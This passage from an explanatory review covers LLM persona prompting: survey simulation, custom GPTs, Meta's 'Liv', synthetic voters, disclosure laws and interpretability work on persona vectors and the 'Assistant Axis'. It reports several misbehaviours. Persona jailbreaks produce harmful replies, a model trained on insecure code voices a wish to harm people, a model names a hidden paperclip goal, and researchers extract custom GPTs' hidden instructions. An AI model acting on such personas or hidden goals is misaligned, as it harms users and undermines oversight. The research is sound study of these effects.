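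A party label implies opinions on many issues, and real supporters disagree with their party on some of them. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) therefore includes such exceptions in its personas. One is a liberal and strong Democrat who is "noticeably more conservative" on taxes than people with similar politics and "noticeably more liberal" on transportation spending.

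Personality traits describe temperament. The Big Five model scores people on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A prompt can state a score directly ("Openness: Extremely High") or describe someone who behaves that way. These traits don't specify opinions, since an extrovert can favour or oppose higher taxes. *The Personality Trap* (2026) uses a different questionnaire, the EPQR-A, and has models write personas from true-or-false answers to it. One example describes a person who isn't talkative, worries about debt and prefers "to go your own way rather than act by the rules". The models also give these personas demographic attributes, which they infer from the temperament.

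Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values divides what people want from life into ten broad values, including security, tradition, achievement and benevolence, which can conflict. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) took 14,000 participants in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries, and gave the model each person's answers to 21 items based on this theory. In the survey, each item describes a person in a short portrait and asks respondents how similar they are to that person. The prompt shortens the portrait to a label, such as "Being humble and modest, not drawing attention", followed by the respondent's answer.

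Schwartz's theory is largely about priorities, which a list of separate ratings can hide. In Suchecki and Florès's sample prompt, the respondent says that all 21 items are at least "a little like me". She values both following rules and making her own decisions, but rates the second more highly. The model has to compare lines several items apart to detect this.

Moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others developed, sorts moral concerns into categories such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. A prompt based on it might read, "When you judge whether something is wrong, you care most about whether someone was disloyal." This tells the model how the persona would justify a judgement, but the model still has to decide who was disloyal to whom.

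Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, build personas from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about religion, family, politics and other subjects. They use the ten items behind the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map, which places societies on two scales, from traditional to secular-rational values and from survival to self-expression values. A language model writes one sentence beginning with "You" for each possible answer to each item. A persona is the set of sentences that match one real respondent's answers.

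Their instructions tell the model to prevent unwanted inferences. A sentence about opposing homosexuality shouldn't imply that the person is conservative in general, and one about having voted shouldn't imply a strong interest in politics. Versions without this precaution predicted survey answers less accurately.

The difference is easiest to see with one value, tradition. In the format that Suchecki and Florès used, a strong attachment to it looks like this:

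> Following traditions and customs: Very much like me

An invented sentence following the instructions of Abels and colleagues might be:

> You care a great deal about keeping up traditions and customs, though this alone doesn't make you religious or settle how you vote.

The label is closer to the respondent's answer, but a model may infer from it that she attends church weekly and votes conservative. The sentence discourages both guesses. If she is religious, the prompt can include that in a separate sentence, based on her answer to a question about religion.

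### The argument that demographics are only proxies

Abels and colleagues argue that demographic attributes are proxies for the values that shape people's political and social attitudes. A model told to answer as "a 58-year-old Hispanic woman" has to infer what such women tend to value and then how someone with those values would answer. The first inference relies on associations in the model's training text, which may be stereotyped, or sparse for countries that appear less often in that text. Stating the values in the prompt removes the need for that inference. In tests by Abels and colleagues, value personas predicted national averages more accurately than demographic ones.

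Other evidence supports the claim that demographics leave much of a person's opinion open. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Hwang and others on people who share the same basic demographics. Their agreement scores clustered around 0.5 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The paper also cites Hu and Collier, who studied people labelling text, for example as offensive or not, and found that the labellers' persona attributes usually explained less than 10 percent of the variation in their labels.

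It is less clear that values are what's missing. Suchecki and Florès measured how well 31 attributes predicted real Europeans' answers to 15 attitude questions. The attributes were country, nine facts about background and circumstances, and 21 value items, and together they accounted for only about 19 percent of the variation. The values contributed roughly a third of that, less than country and personal circumstances combined. Some of the questions favour this result, since satisfaction with life probably depends on health and income as well as values. But the same is true of the questions that Abels and colleagues used. One is about the respondent's health, which age probably predicts better than respect for tradition does.

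Demographics can also affect opinions through experience. Two people with identical values may differ in their confidence in the police because officers have treated them differently. Calling demographics a proxy for values is therefore too dismissive for some questions, although it fits well when a researcher uses age and sex to guess someone's moral views. A researcher studying what a model associates with "a Black woman" also needs to use that label rather than a description of her values.

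Value personas also need more data than demographic ones. Anyone can write "a 30-year-old man from Ghana", but a realistic set of value profiles for Ghana requires a survey of Ghanaians' values. Abels and colleagues still included the country in their value prompts, though leaving it out made only a modest difference.

### Who and what the sets leave out

Personas rarely specify social class. Economic status is an attribute in five of the 63 studies that Batzner and colleagues reviewed, and elsewhere income or education usually has to serve as a proxy for class. A plumber who owns a firm may earn more than a university lecturer, and neither person's income indicates their parents' occupations. Privacy protection also limits the evidence on class. Rupprecht and colleagues used the openly available version of the German survey, which gives less detail on age, origin, occupation and income and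 omits fine-grained location.

Disability is equally rare, and the persona "a physically-disabled person" covers both a wheelchair user and someone with chronic pain. Non-binary gender appears in seven of the 63 studies, and source data may be one reason it isn't included more often. For example, the voter personas in *Reading Between the Tokens* (2026) use categories from national election surveys, and their only genders are male and female.

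The categories also reflect where researchers work. Forty percent of the papers that Batzner and colleagues reviewed have at least one US-based author, and race or ethnicity is among the most common attributes. The German personas instead record nationality and whether someone lives in the East or the West, a division that still matters in Germany but would mean little in an American prompt. Caste can affect whom people in India marry and what work they do, but it isn't among the twelve attributes that Batzner and colleagues list. Some studies may still have used it, but a researcher who takes attributes from the usual list would leave it out.

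The usual list can also make a label look more precise than it is. "An Asian person" might be a farmer in Vietnam, a software engineer in Bangalore or a Californian whose grandparents came from Japan. Americans often use "Asian" for people of East Asian descent, while Britons more often use it for people with family origins in India, Pakistan or Bangladesh. Few people in Osaka would describe themselves to their neighbours as Asian, so the label suggests someone living where Asians are a minority.

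If a model's answers change under this label, the researcher can't tell which of these people it was portraying, or whether it portrayed the same one each time. "A Korean American accountant in Los Angeles" is much clearer, but it describes far fewer people, and a result for that persona may not hold for the farmer in Vietnam.

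## How common the practice is and why it has spread

Developers often give a model a role. Mao, He and Chen (2025), in *From Prompts to Templates*, examined 2,163 prompt templates from open-source applications and found that 28.4 percent specified who or what the model was acting as. A template is a prompt with blanks that software fills in, for example with a customer's question. Counts of developers' prompts don't show how often these roles include a race, a religion or an age.

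### Roles in developers' prompts

Mao and colleagues used a public collection of prompts found, as of 10 January 2024, on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They kept English prompts from recently updated projects with at least five stars (similar to "likes"). A language model picked out the templates and labelled their parts, and two people checked a random 5 percent of the prompts. On average 86 percent of the labels were correct, but the model got every label right in only 66 percent of the prompts, so the 28.4 percent could easily be off by a few percentage points.

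The figure is also nearly three years old, and the share may have risen or fallen since. Anthropic was still promoting roles as a way to improve accuracy in 2025 but has since stopped, which may have led some developers to drop their expert personas. Companion apps, however, can hardly work without a persona.

When a template includes a role, the role comes first with a probability of 0.87, compared with 0.65 for the task itself. Roles are more common than sample answers, which appear in 19.9 percent of templates, even though sample answers give the model much more to imitate.

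Mao and colleagues' count combines demographic identities with job titles and other roles. They took their categories from four guides to prompt writing and merged "profile", "capacity", "role" and "persona" into one label. Two of their examples, "You are a music recommendation system" and an AI assistant acting as a content advisor for a tech blog, specify no demographic trait such as age or religion. Demographic personas therefore make up at most about 28 percent of these templates, and probably far less.

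The sample also omits prompts from companies that keep their code private and prompts that ordinary users type into a chat window. It counts each template once, whether the template runs in a student's demo or in a tool with thousands of users.

### Custom GPTs

Custom GPTs are one example of what people without programming skills build. In November 2023, OpenAI let paying ChatGPT users create their own versions of the chatbot by describing in ordinary language how it should behave. Zhao, Ikram and Kaafar (2024), in *GPTs Window Shopping*, analysed 334,348 of these, all created by 20 January 2024. A year later, Su, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *GPT Store Mining and Analysis*, found 722,349, made by 292,403 developers. OpenAI's own count is more than 3 million.

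OpenAI's total covers the GPTs that people have created. Su and colleagues counted only those they could find through keyword searches and third-party directories, because OpenAI's store has no complete list. They also noticed that many GPTs in an older dataset had disappeared.

Most custom GPTs get very little use. About 90 percent of those Su and colleagues found had fewer than 100 conversations, and fewer than 0.1 percent had more than 100,000. The total of three million custom GPTs therefore reflects how easy they are to make more than how many people talk to one.

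Almost every custom GPT has at least a minimal persona. Su and colleagues tested 2,005 of them for security flaws and asked each to reveal its hidden instructions "starting from 'You are [GPTs' name]'", so they evidently expected the instructions to open by telling the model who it was. But a name such as "Contract Helper" assigns no demographic group or values. The most frequent words in creators' store descriptions include "expert", "guide", "help" and "assist", which suggests that most creators had expertise in mind.

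The store's figures also give a rough idea of what people use custom GPTs for. Among GPTs with a category, those for education account for about a quarter of the recorded conversations and those for lifestyle about 6 percent. There is no category for role-play or companionship. A role-play GPT might be listed under "Lifestyle", "Writing", "Other" or no category, so the figures can't show what share of conversations are role-play.

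### Why people assign personas

Persona prompting has spread largely because it costs little. A developer can also specialise a model by training it further, but Zhao and colleagues point out that collecting the data and repeating the training may cost more than a small developer can afford. Writing a prompt requires no data collection or further training. Custom GPTs also removed the need for programming, and users created 27,896 of them on a single day in the feature's first week.

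One creator in the data, aikitcentral.com, had published 9,401 GPTs, which together had drawn 42,344 conversations, an average of fewer than five each. Nobody would train that many models for so little use, but writing that many descriptions is feasible, particularly if a language model writes them.

Companies also want their chatbots to have a recognisable character. Su and colleagues counted 21,437 teams among the creators and say that organisations often build customer service bots and educational aids. A support bot needs a name and the same tone in every conversation, and a system prompt can supply both, as it does for AcmeBot in Anthropic's example. A menu of personalities such as "cheerful" and "blunt" can work the same way, since the software only has to insert a different paragraph into the prompt for each.

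Personalization applies the same idea to a single user. In every store category, about half to two thirds of the GPTs had ten conversations or fewer. Many of these are presumably abandoned experiments. But Su and colleagues also describe individuals who build GPTs around niche or personal interests, so a GPT with little use, such as a vocabulary coach with eight conversations, may still have done what its maker wanted.

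Companies that offer companion chatbots are selling the persona itself. A user who returns every evening expects the same character, with the same name, history and manner. *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis of a 2026 bill, calls companion chatbots "increasingly prevalent" and connects their appeal with loneliness. Social media companies have also seen an opportunity in AI characters. According to The Advocate, Meta and its users had made hundreds of thousands of them by January 2025, including some that imitated the people who made them. That number covers all kinds of characters, not only companions.

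Researchers and AI developers also use personas to generate varied data and to test models for bias. A model asked for a maths problem a thousand times will produce many similar problems, and putting a different persona in each request is a simple way to vary them. This was the purpose of the billion descriptions in Persona Hub. Personas make bias testing easy because swapping one label for another takes seconds, while a comparable experiment on human prejudice requires recruiting and paying participants and usually an ethics review.

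The same saving attracts opinion researchers. Synthetic respondents don't drop out, get bored or need to be paid, and market researchers can question a million buyer personas about a product that doesn't exist yet.

### What a synthetic survey costs

The interview project mentioned earlier paid 1,052 people up to $100 each, so participants alone could have cost as much as $105,200. For comparison, suppose a researcher gives 1,052 personas 20 questions each, one at a time. If each prompt runs to 200 tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure text), the model has to read

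$$1{,}052 \times 20 \times 200 \approx 4.2 \text{ million tokens.}$$

At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, this costs about $21. The replies add very little if each is a single number.

The comparison overstates the savings from a synthetic survey, because a long interview yields far more information than 20 multiple-choice answers. People can complete a short questionnaire in a few minutes, for much less than $100 each. Still, paying the 1,052 people only $2 each would cost about $2,100, or 100 times as much as the synthetic version.

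The gap narrows when the personas are more detailed. With a 10,000-token interview transcript in every prompt, the same 20 questions cost a little over $1,000. More importantly, somebody has to interview the people first, and that costs as much as it ever did, even though questioning their digital twins again is cheap. A firm that sells synthetic respondents also charges for its software and staff, so its customers pay more than the cost of running the model.

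The price matters only if the answers are worth having, and their accuracy varies considerably by question and by group.

### Meta's "Liv"

In 2023, Meta launched AI-generated profiles on Instagram and Facebook. One was "Liv", whose bio read "Proud Black queer momma of 2 & truth-teller". The company had assigned it a race, a sexuality, a family and a temperament. Liv posted pictures of its "children" on a beach and of badly decorated Christmas cookies, and users could chat with it. CNN's *Meta scrambles to delete its own AI accounts after backlash intensifies* (2025) notes that the profile was labelled "AI managed by Meta" and that each picture carried a small watermark.

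Meta described the profiles as an early experiment with AI characters. GZERO Media's *Meta wants AI users but maybe not like this* reports that Meta's broader aim for such characters was to make its platforms "more entertaining and engaging". The experiment failed by that measure. 404 Media's *Meta's AI Profiles Are Indistinguishable From Terrible Spam That Took Over Facebook* reports that users almost universally ignored the profiles and that the remaining ones had posted nothing since April 2024.

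People noticed Meta's older AI characters only after 27 December 2024, when Connor Hayes, a Meta vice president, told the *Financial Times* that the company expected AI characters to exist on its platforms much as human accounts do. Users went looking for the characters he described, found the older ones and mistook them for the new product.

Karen Attiah, a *Washington Post* columnist, then asked Liv about the people who had made it. Liv replied that its team consisted of "10 white men, 1 white woman, and 1 Asian male". In Axios' *Meta deletes 2023 AI-generated profiles after uproar* (2025), Liv also calls its own existence harmful. These answers are better read as text that fits the conversation than as the confession many readers took them for, and they are weak evidence of who worked on Liv. A persona prompt has no obvious reason to include a staff list, and a model asked a pointed question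 about representation may well produce a contrite answer with convincing numbers.

The same caution applies to a more disturbing claim. According to Star Observer's *Meta Wipes Scrutinised AI Accounts*, Liv told Attiah that it changed its life story based on the user's perceived ethnicity. A chat model could certainly do this, since Liv's bio doesn't specify where it grew up. Confirming that it did would have required comparing Liv's conversations with different people.

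Critics called the profile "digital blackface", a term for the use of a Black identity online by people who aren't Black. Others accused Meta of appropriating marginalized communities, including through profiles such as "Becca", a "dog mom" depicted as a woman of colour. Instagram users also found that they couldn't block or report the characters.

On 3 January 2025, Meta removed Liv and 27 other personas. Its spokesperson, Liz Sweeney, said the reason was the blocking problem, which she called a bug. The A.V. Club's *Meta says the crappy AI bots going viral this week* quotes a longer statement in which Sweeney added that the accounts "were managed by humans", so it is uncertain how far the model was responsible for Liv's posts. Meta didn't give up on AI characters, and Sweeney said Hayes had been describing the company's vision for them.

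Liv's critics knew it was an AI, because it was clearly labeled, but they still objected to a company inventing a Black lesbian mother's life and using it to keep people on its platform. A company can mostly avoid this criticism by using a cheerful mechanic as the persona, since imitation seldom harms mechanics. A survey researcher who prompts a model with "a Black woman" faces a milder form of the objection, because that persona stays in a dataset, whereas Liv posted pictures of its children.

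### Synthetic voters in the 2026 midterms

Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reported in April that Republican strategists were using simulated voters in the campaign for the 2026 US midterm elections. One supplier was Aaru, a company that tries to predict human behaviour. It builds a pool of AI agents to stand in for the voters of a particular area. A campaign can then poll the agents about a candidate or the president's handling of an issue, or show them an advertisement before paying to broadcast it.

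Another platform, MiroFish, forecasts how opinion will change. Campaign staff load polling data and news stories and ask how voters would react to an event, such as the end of the Iran war. A conventional poll can ask people to imagine the event, but people are often bad at predicting their own reactions, and it is far from clear that a model predicts them any better.

Republicans who had used Aaru told Axios that it was much faster and cheaper than traditional polling, and that it did a good job of designing what an area's voters look like. But a realistic mix of simulated voters is only weak evidence that their answers are realistic. A pool can contain exactly the right number of 58-year-old Catholic women, and their simulated opinions can still be wrong.

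Democrats were slower to adopt AI in general. Many of their operatives worried about privacy and their own jobs, and the Democratic National Committee barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude but allowed Gemini. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants, 64 percent of Republican consultants and 49 percent of Democratic ones used AI daily. These numbers include every use of AI, from writing emails to analysing data, so they don't show how many consultants polled synthetic voters.

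Claudio Novelli, a researcher at Yale's Digital Ethics Lab, has worked with colleagues on rules for when a political party could reasonably use an AI-simulated focus group. The rules, which Novelli discussed in an interview for *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), start from what the party wants to know. Under them, a party shouldn't use a simulation at all if it wants to understand how people feel about an issue or make sense of politics, because focus groups reveal such things partly through silences, embarrassment and body language, which a simulation lacks.

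If the party is instead choosing an action, such as which message to run, whether it is acceptable to use synthetic voters depends on the stakes and on how closely the simulation matches real people. Novelli accepts them for internal brainstorming, where a bad idea does little harm, but rejects them for decisions such as whether to enter an alliance.

Asking a general chatbot to invent a voter is the least faithful option. Novelli warns that models imitate average behaviour well but outliers badly, and that outliers matter in politics because they influence other people. Digital twins are the most faithful option but raise the most legal problems, since each one copies a real person. Novelli therefore prefers a simulated population whose attributes match the real distribution without copying any individual. This is sensible for privacy, but the model still has to supply the opinions, so the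 problem of outliers remains.

The trade magazine *Campaigns & Elections* published a sharper objection on election day. In *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters*, Porter (2026) imagines a manager who asks a model, the morning after a debate, what undecided voters now think. The model produces a convincing answer within minutes, but "no voter actually gave it". Porter thinks the answer is dangerous because it is plausible, whereas a ridiculous one would at least warn the campaign. Porter also points out that opinions about a household product may hold for six months, but political opinions can change much faster, so old data is a poorer guide to them.

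Part of this objection depends on what the campaign would have done without the simulation. A campaign gives up real evidence if it uses a simulation when it could have commissioned a poll. But if it has only hours to choose an advertisement, it would otherwise rely on the instincts of a few staff members, who aren't undecided voters either. Even then, the campaign may trust the simulation more than it would trust its staff, because the results come as percentages.

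Jennifer Stromer-Galley, a professor at Syracuse University who has studied campaign technology since 1996, raised a different worry with Karpas. Political leaders help decide what the public thinks about. If they learn what "the public" believes from a model and repeat it in speeches, people may come to see an artificial opinion as the common one. Stromer-Galley concedes that human focus groups never captured opinion perfectly either. But those groups included members of the public, who could say things that nobody in the campaign had expected.

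Axios did not name any campaign or race in which simulated voters decided anything. Without that information, only the companies and their clients can compare the simulations with the results of 3 November, and they have an obvious interest in publishing just the successes.

### Disclosure laws

Lawmakers have mostly dealt with users who believe that a chatbot character is human, a narrower problem than the ones that Liv and the synthetic voters raised. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), a companion chatbot law passed in October 2025, covers AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. If such a chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it was human, its operator must give a clear and conspicuous notice that it isn't. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages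 or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The definition depends on what the system can do, so an operator can't avoid it by leaving out the persona prompt. The prompt still matters to the test of whether people would be misled, because "You are a 58-year-old woman named Teresa" is much more likely to make people mistake the system for a human than "You are a friendly robot". OpenAI's rules let a developer override some of the model's honesty defaults, but a system prompt can't cancel the operator's legal duties.

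For adult users, the law doesn't restrict the character itself. The operator has to give the notice, but can do so in a banner above the conversation while Teresa keeps talking about her grandchildren. The law also exempts chatbots that companies use only for customer service, including one with Teresa's name and biography, and video game characters that talk only about the game and avoid certain sensitive topics.

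California went much further to protect children in 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a second law, "Adam's Law", on 10 September (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). It is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the law, saying it "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools".

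Lecher's account of the case mentions no identity assigned to ChatGPT, a general assistant, but the rules that followed restrict what a persona may do. From 1 July 2027, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), operators must take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from telling a child that it is human, conscious or capable of emotion. They must also try to stop it from expressing romantic interest, claiming a special understanding of the child, or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support.

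These restrictions rule out much of what defines a companion. They also contain no exception for fiction, so a pirate captain character who tells a twelve-year-old that he is human could cause trouble for the operator. The phrase "reasonable measures" leaves some leeway, and a court may decide that an obvious game misleads nobody.

Other provisions limit children by default to one hour per session and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these limits. When an operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child direct access to a crisis line.

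The 2025 law requires operators to tell users they know are minors that they are talking to AI, and to remind them at least every three hours. The 2026 law deletes these rules, probably from 1 January 2027, when most California laws passed the previous year take effect. Its own requirement to notify children starts six months later, which may leave a gap. The general duty towards anyone who might be misled still applies during those six months.

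The duty to disclose is broader in the European Union. Since 2 August 2026, providers of any AI system designed to interact directly with people have had to make sure those people know it is AI, unless this is obvious from the context. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the duty applies whatever the system's level of risk. It therefore covers the customer service persona Teresa, which California exempts. The law firm Covington notes that European guidelines name AI companions among the systems covered, and that users must get the information by their first interaction.

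China's rules come closest to describing a persona. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued them on 10 April 2026, according to Just Security, and they took effect on 15 July. They apply only to services that both simulate a natural person's personality, thinking and communication style and sustain an emotional interaction with the user. They exempt ordinary customer service and work assistants.

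Duball reports in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* that providers must detect emotional distress, intervene in a crisis and curb addictive use. They also must not train models on sensitive personal data from these conversations. That could be a real constraint, since people tell a companion things they would never put in a survey. The maximum fine, even when a violation harms someone's life or health, is 200,000 yuan (roughly $30,000), which is small for a large company.

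California's notice requirement and the EU's duty to identify a chatbot both protect the person talking to the chatbot. When a campaign polls synthetic voters, that person is a staff member who already knows the voters are simulated. Neither rule requires the campaign to tell anyone else that it based its new message on answers from 1,000 simulated voters.

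## How a persona instruction acts on the model: theory and internal measurements

The main explanation of persona prompting is that a language model always predicts what some speaker would say next, and the prompt changes which speakers are likely. On this view, a persona prompt needs no special mechanism, because "You are a devout rural voter" is evidence about who is talking, and the model continues the text accordingly.

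### From role-play to persona selection

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) gave an early version of this account. When a chat begins with a description of one participant, the most likely continuation is what someone who fits the description would say. The novels and screenplays in the training text also supply stock plots, so a conversation that starts to resemble a love triangle can lead a chatbot to play the rejected lover, whether or not its developer wanted that.

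Shanahan and colleagues think a model is more like an improviser than an actor who studies one part in advance. It has a range of possible characters, which narrows as the conversation goes on. They compare this to a game of 20 Questions. A chatbot told to "think of an object" gives answers that fit its earlier ones without first choosing an object. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that fits equally well. Similarly, a model playing the devout rural voter has no particular number of children until the conversation calls for one, and a second attempt may produce a different number.

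Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about base models and deliberately left open whether the characters have any representation inside the network. Marks and colleagues made stronger claims in 2026, when they set out the persona selection model. Under this theory, post-training refines the Assistant character but leaves the language model able to simulate others, so a persona prompt can shift it towards one of them.

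Much of the evidence comes from training experiments. A model trained to put security flaws into its code also began to express a desire to harm people. Another model, trained to use archaic names for birds, stated that the United States has 38 states, as if it were the nineteenth century. Marks and colleagues argue that the training answers changed each model's estimate of what sort of person the Assistant is. When the user requests in the training data explicitly ask for insecure code, the same answers no longer imply a malicious author, and the model's character doesn't change broadly.

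The Assistant's behaviour also shows traces of other characters. It sometimes describes itself as human, and it can borrow from fictional AIs. When researchers began a Claude model's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model gave its goal as making paperclips, a standard example from stories about dangerous AI. Post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded that goal, so the model probably took it from its training text. Activity inside the network provides further evidence. When researchers add the patterns that appear when people in the training text are sycophantic or secretive, the Assistant behaves the same way.

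This is good evidence that models reuse human characters, but most of it concerns the Assistant and how training changes it. Extending it to demographic persona prompts is an inference, though a natural one, since prompts and training examples can both supply evidence about the speaker. Marks and colleagues also fitted the theory to results that were mostly known already. The opposite result for the bird names would have been hard to reconcile with the theory, but the opposite result for insecure code would have been easier, because careless programmers write insecure code too.

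Some of the theory's defences make it harder to refute. Models make mistakes that few people would, such as saying that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Marks and colleagues attribute these to the model's limited ability to play a competent character, as a novelist who is bad at chemistry might write a chemist who gets chemistry wrong. This explanation is plausible, but it means that inhuman behaviour alone doesn't count against the theory.

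They are also unsure how much of a model's behaviour its characters explain. On one extreme view, called the "shoggoth" view after a fictional monster, the network has its own goals and wears the Assistant as a mask. On the opposite view, the network has no goals and runs characters much as an operating system runs programs. An intermediate possibility is a simple "router" that learns to switch between characters when switching earns a reward.

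One experiment suggests that the Assistant can affect text that isn't in its own voice. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide the next task. Heads meant a probability exercise, and tails meant code for poisoning a city's water supply. The model continued the message with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Over many variants, the base model split roughly evenly. They suggest that the Assistant's traits may carry over to other characters. If so, when a chat model answers as a devout rural voter, the Assistant's traits will partly shape its answers, which is one way post-training could change a persona's answers.

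### A sum over possible speakers

With $x$, $c$ and $y$ again standing for the question, the system prompt and the answer, and $z$ for a possible speaker, the account is

$$P(y \mid x, c) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid x, c)\, P(y \mid x, z)$$

The first factor is the probability of each speaker given the prompt, and the second is the probability that this speaker would give this answer. The formula assumes that once the speaker is known, the prompt doesn't further affect the probability of the answer. Post-training raises the first factor for the Assistant, and a persona prompt raises it for a different speaker.

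Suppose the prompt is "You are a deer hunter" and the question is whether to raise fuel taxes to pay for more buses. Suppose also that 80 percent of the deer hunters in the training text are conservative and 20 percent are liberal, and that 10 percent of the conservatives and 70 percent of the liberals would support the tax. The probability of a yes is

$$0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.22$$

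The prompt mentions only hunting, but the answer depends mostly on the politics the model associates with it. Suppose 40 percent of real deer hunters were liberal, and the model was right about how both kinds of hunter view the tax. The correct figure would then be 34 percent, and the model's would be 12 points too low because its training text overrepresents one kind. Neither figure would accurately describe a liberal hunter's views.

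The first answer also affects the next one. If it is no, the probability that the speaker is conservative rises from 80 percent to about 92 percent ($0.72 / 0.78$), so a later question about school meals will probably get a more conservative answer. Over a long interview, a mild association can become a stereotype this way. Adding "You have always voted for the Democrats" counteracts this. If that raises the probability that the speaker is liberal to 95 percent, support for the tax rises to 67 percent.

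The formula can't be tested on a single question, because some mixture of imaginary speakers can reproduce any set of answer probabilities. Under the theory, though, the same speaker gives many answers, so answers about buses, school meals and fuel prices should be about as consistent with one another as one person's are.

### Style, and text about a group

A persona prompt might instead change little more than style. The voter's reply would mention church and distrust of the county, but the recommendation would still be the default Assistant's. If so, asking for only a number should remove most of the persona's effect, because a number has no style. If the persona selection account is right, the number should change too, at least when the real group differs from the Assistant on the question.

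The prompt might also lead the model to draw on text written about a group instead of by it. Outsiders have written a lot about devout rural voters in newspapers, novels and jokes. The numbers would then shift towards what outsiders believe, and the replies would exaggerate whatever sets the group apart. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) reports something like this for Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas, whose self-descriptions contained more group-marking words and varied less.

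This second possibility can fit within the persona selection model, which counts fictional characters among the possible speakers, including a city novelist's idea of a rural voter. A language model could therefore select a speaker as the theory describes and still produce an outsider's caricature. It is hard to tell from replies alone which text a persona came from, so some researchers have looked inside the network.

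### Finding a direction inside a network

At each layer of a network, every token has a long list of numbers, its *activations*. In Llama 3.1 8B, a widely studied open model with about 8 billion parameters, the list has 4,096 numbers, which researchers treat as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. To find a direction for a role, they average the activations while the model plays the role and subtract the average while it doesn't:

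$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{role}} - \bar{h}_{\text{default}}$$

Researchers commonly test $v$ in two ways. In the first, they measure how far new activations lie along $v$ and check whether this predicts the model's behaviour. In the second, called *steering*, they remove the persona from the prompt and add a multiple of $v$ to the activations while the model writes. If the role appears, and adding a random vector of the same length does not produce it, then $v$ can cause the behaviour.

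Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated version of this method for character traits. Given a trait and a short description, the software writes prompts that encourage or discourage the trait and compares the resulting activations. The paper focuses on evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up, in Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Steering with each vector produced the matching behaviour. When system prompts encouraged a trait to varying degrees, its vector became active before the model began its reply. This suggests that the prompt itself puts the model into a particular state, and that the character doesn't come only from the model imitating its own opening words.

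Steering can work through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use, so its success doesn't show that the model relies on the same direction when it follows an ordinary persona prompt. A vector's label may also cover several distinct traits. According to Marks and colleagues, the "evil" vector breaks down into smaller components for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories. A vector for "a religious person" could similarly combine belief, old-fashioned vocabulary and a few prejudices.

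### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues mapped a much larger set of characters in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used 275 roles, from gamer to oracle, and generated 1,200 replies for each by combining five system prompts with 240 questions. A second language model judged whether each reply was in character. They then averaged each role's activations over the replies that were, and looked for the directions along which the roles differed most.

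The leading direction was almost the same in all three models. Bards and ghosts were at one end and consultants and reviewers at the other, with the default Assistant near the consultant end. Lu and colleagues therefore defined an *Assistant Axis*, which runs from the average role to the default Assistant. Steering Qwen away from the Assistant made it more likely to take on a whole identity. When a prompt told the model it was an economist and asked where it came from, the unsteered model's answer named Alibaba, its developer. The steered model's answer gave São Paulo as its birthplace, the sort of unstated detail that the sum over speakers predicts.

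The axis appears to exist before post-training creates the Assistant. When the researchers used it to steer base models, the models more often completed "My job is to" with descriptions of therapists and consultants. They also found nearly identical main directions in the base and chat versions of Gemma. This is weaker evidence, because both versions processed the same replies, all written by the chat model, and differences among those replies could account for some of the similarity. The steering result doesn't have this problem and supports the claim that post-training builds the Assistant from human characters already in the model.

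The axis also helps explain why personas weaken. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the model's position depended mainly on the user's latest message. Coding questions kept it near the Assistant, while emotional disclosures and questions about its own consciousness moved it away. In one conversation, Qwen played an information broker who helps with insider trading. Requests for ordinary explanations gradually moved it back towards the Assistant, and it then refused half the time to help with a fake passport, though it had complied with earlier unethical requests. A persona in the system prompt can therefore weaken just because the user asks practical questions.

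Some users assign a persona to get around a model's refusals. Such prompts produced harmful replies 65 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 percent for the same questions without a persona. Lu and colleagues kept the model's activations from moving too far from the Assistant, which reduced harmful replies by nearly 60 percent without lowering performance on their four ability tests.

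However, a persona's distance from the Assistant doesn't show which character the model is playing. "Angel" and "demon" are about equally far from it, but the model gave more harmful replies as the demon. Lu and colleagues think the assumption that the Assistant corresponds to one straight line is probably wrong. They tested no frontier models and none that used step-by-step reasoning. Outside researchers generally can't look inside the leading commercial models, so most of this evidence comes from smaller, open ones.

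### Occupational role vectors

A direction that works in steering may still represent a particular role poorly. Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, checked this for each of six occupational roles in Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The roles included a mergers lawyer and a professor of corporate law, who know much the same things but approach them differently. The models answered the same 90 questions in every role, 15 from that role's field and 75 from the others'. The researchers subtracted the model's default activations on the same question so that a "lawyer" vector wouldn't just represent legal subjects.

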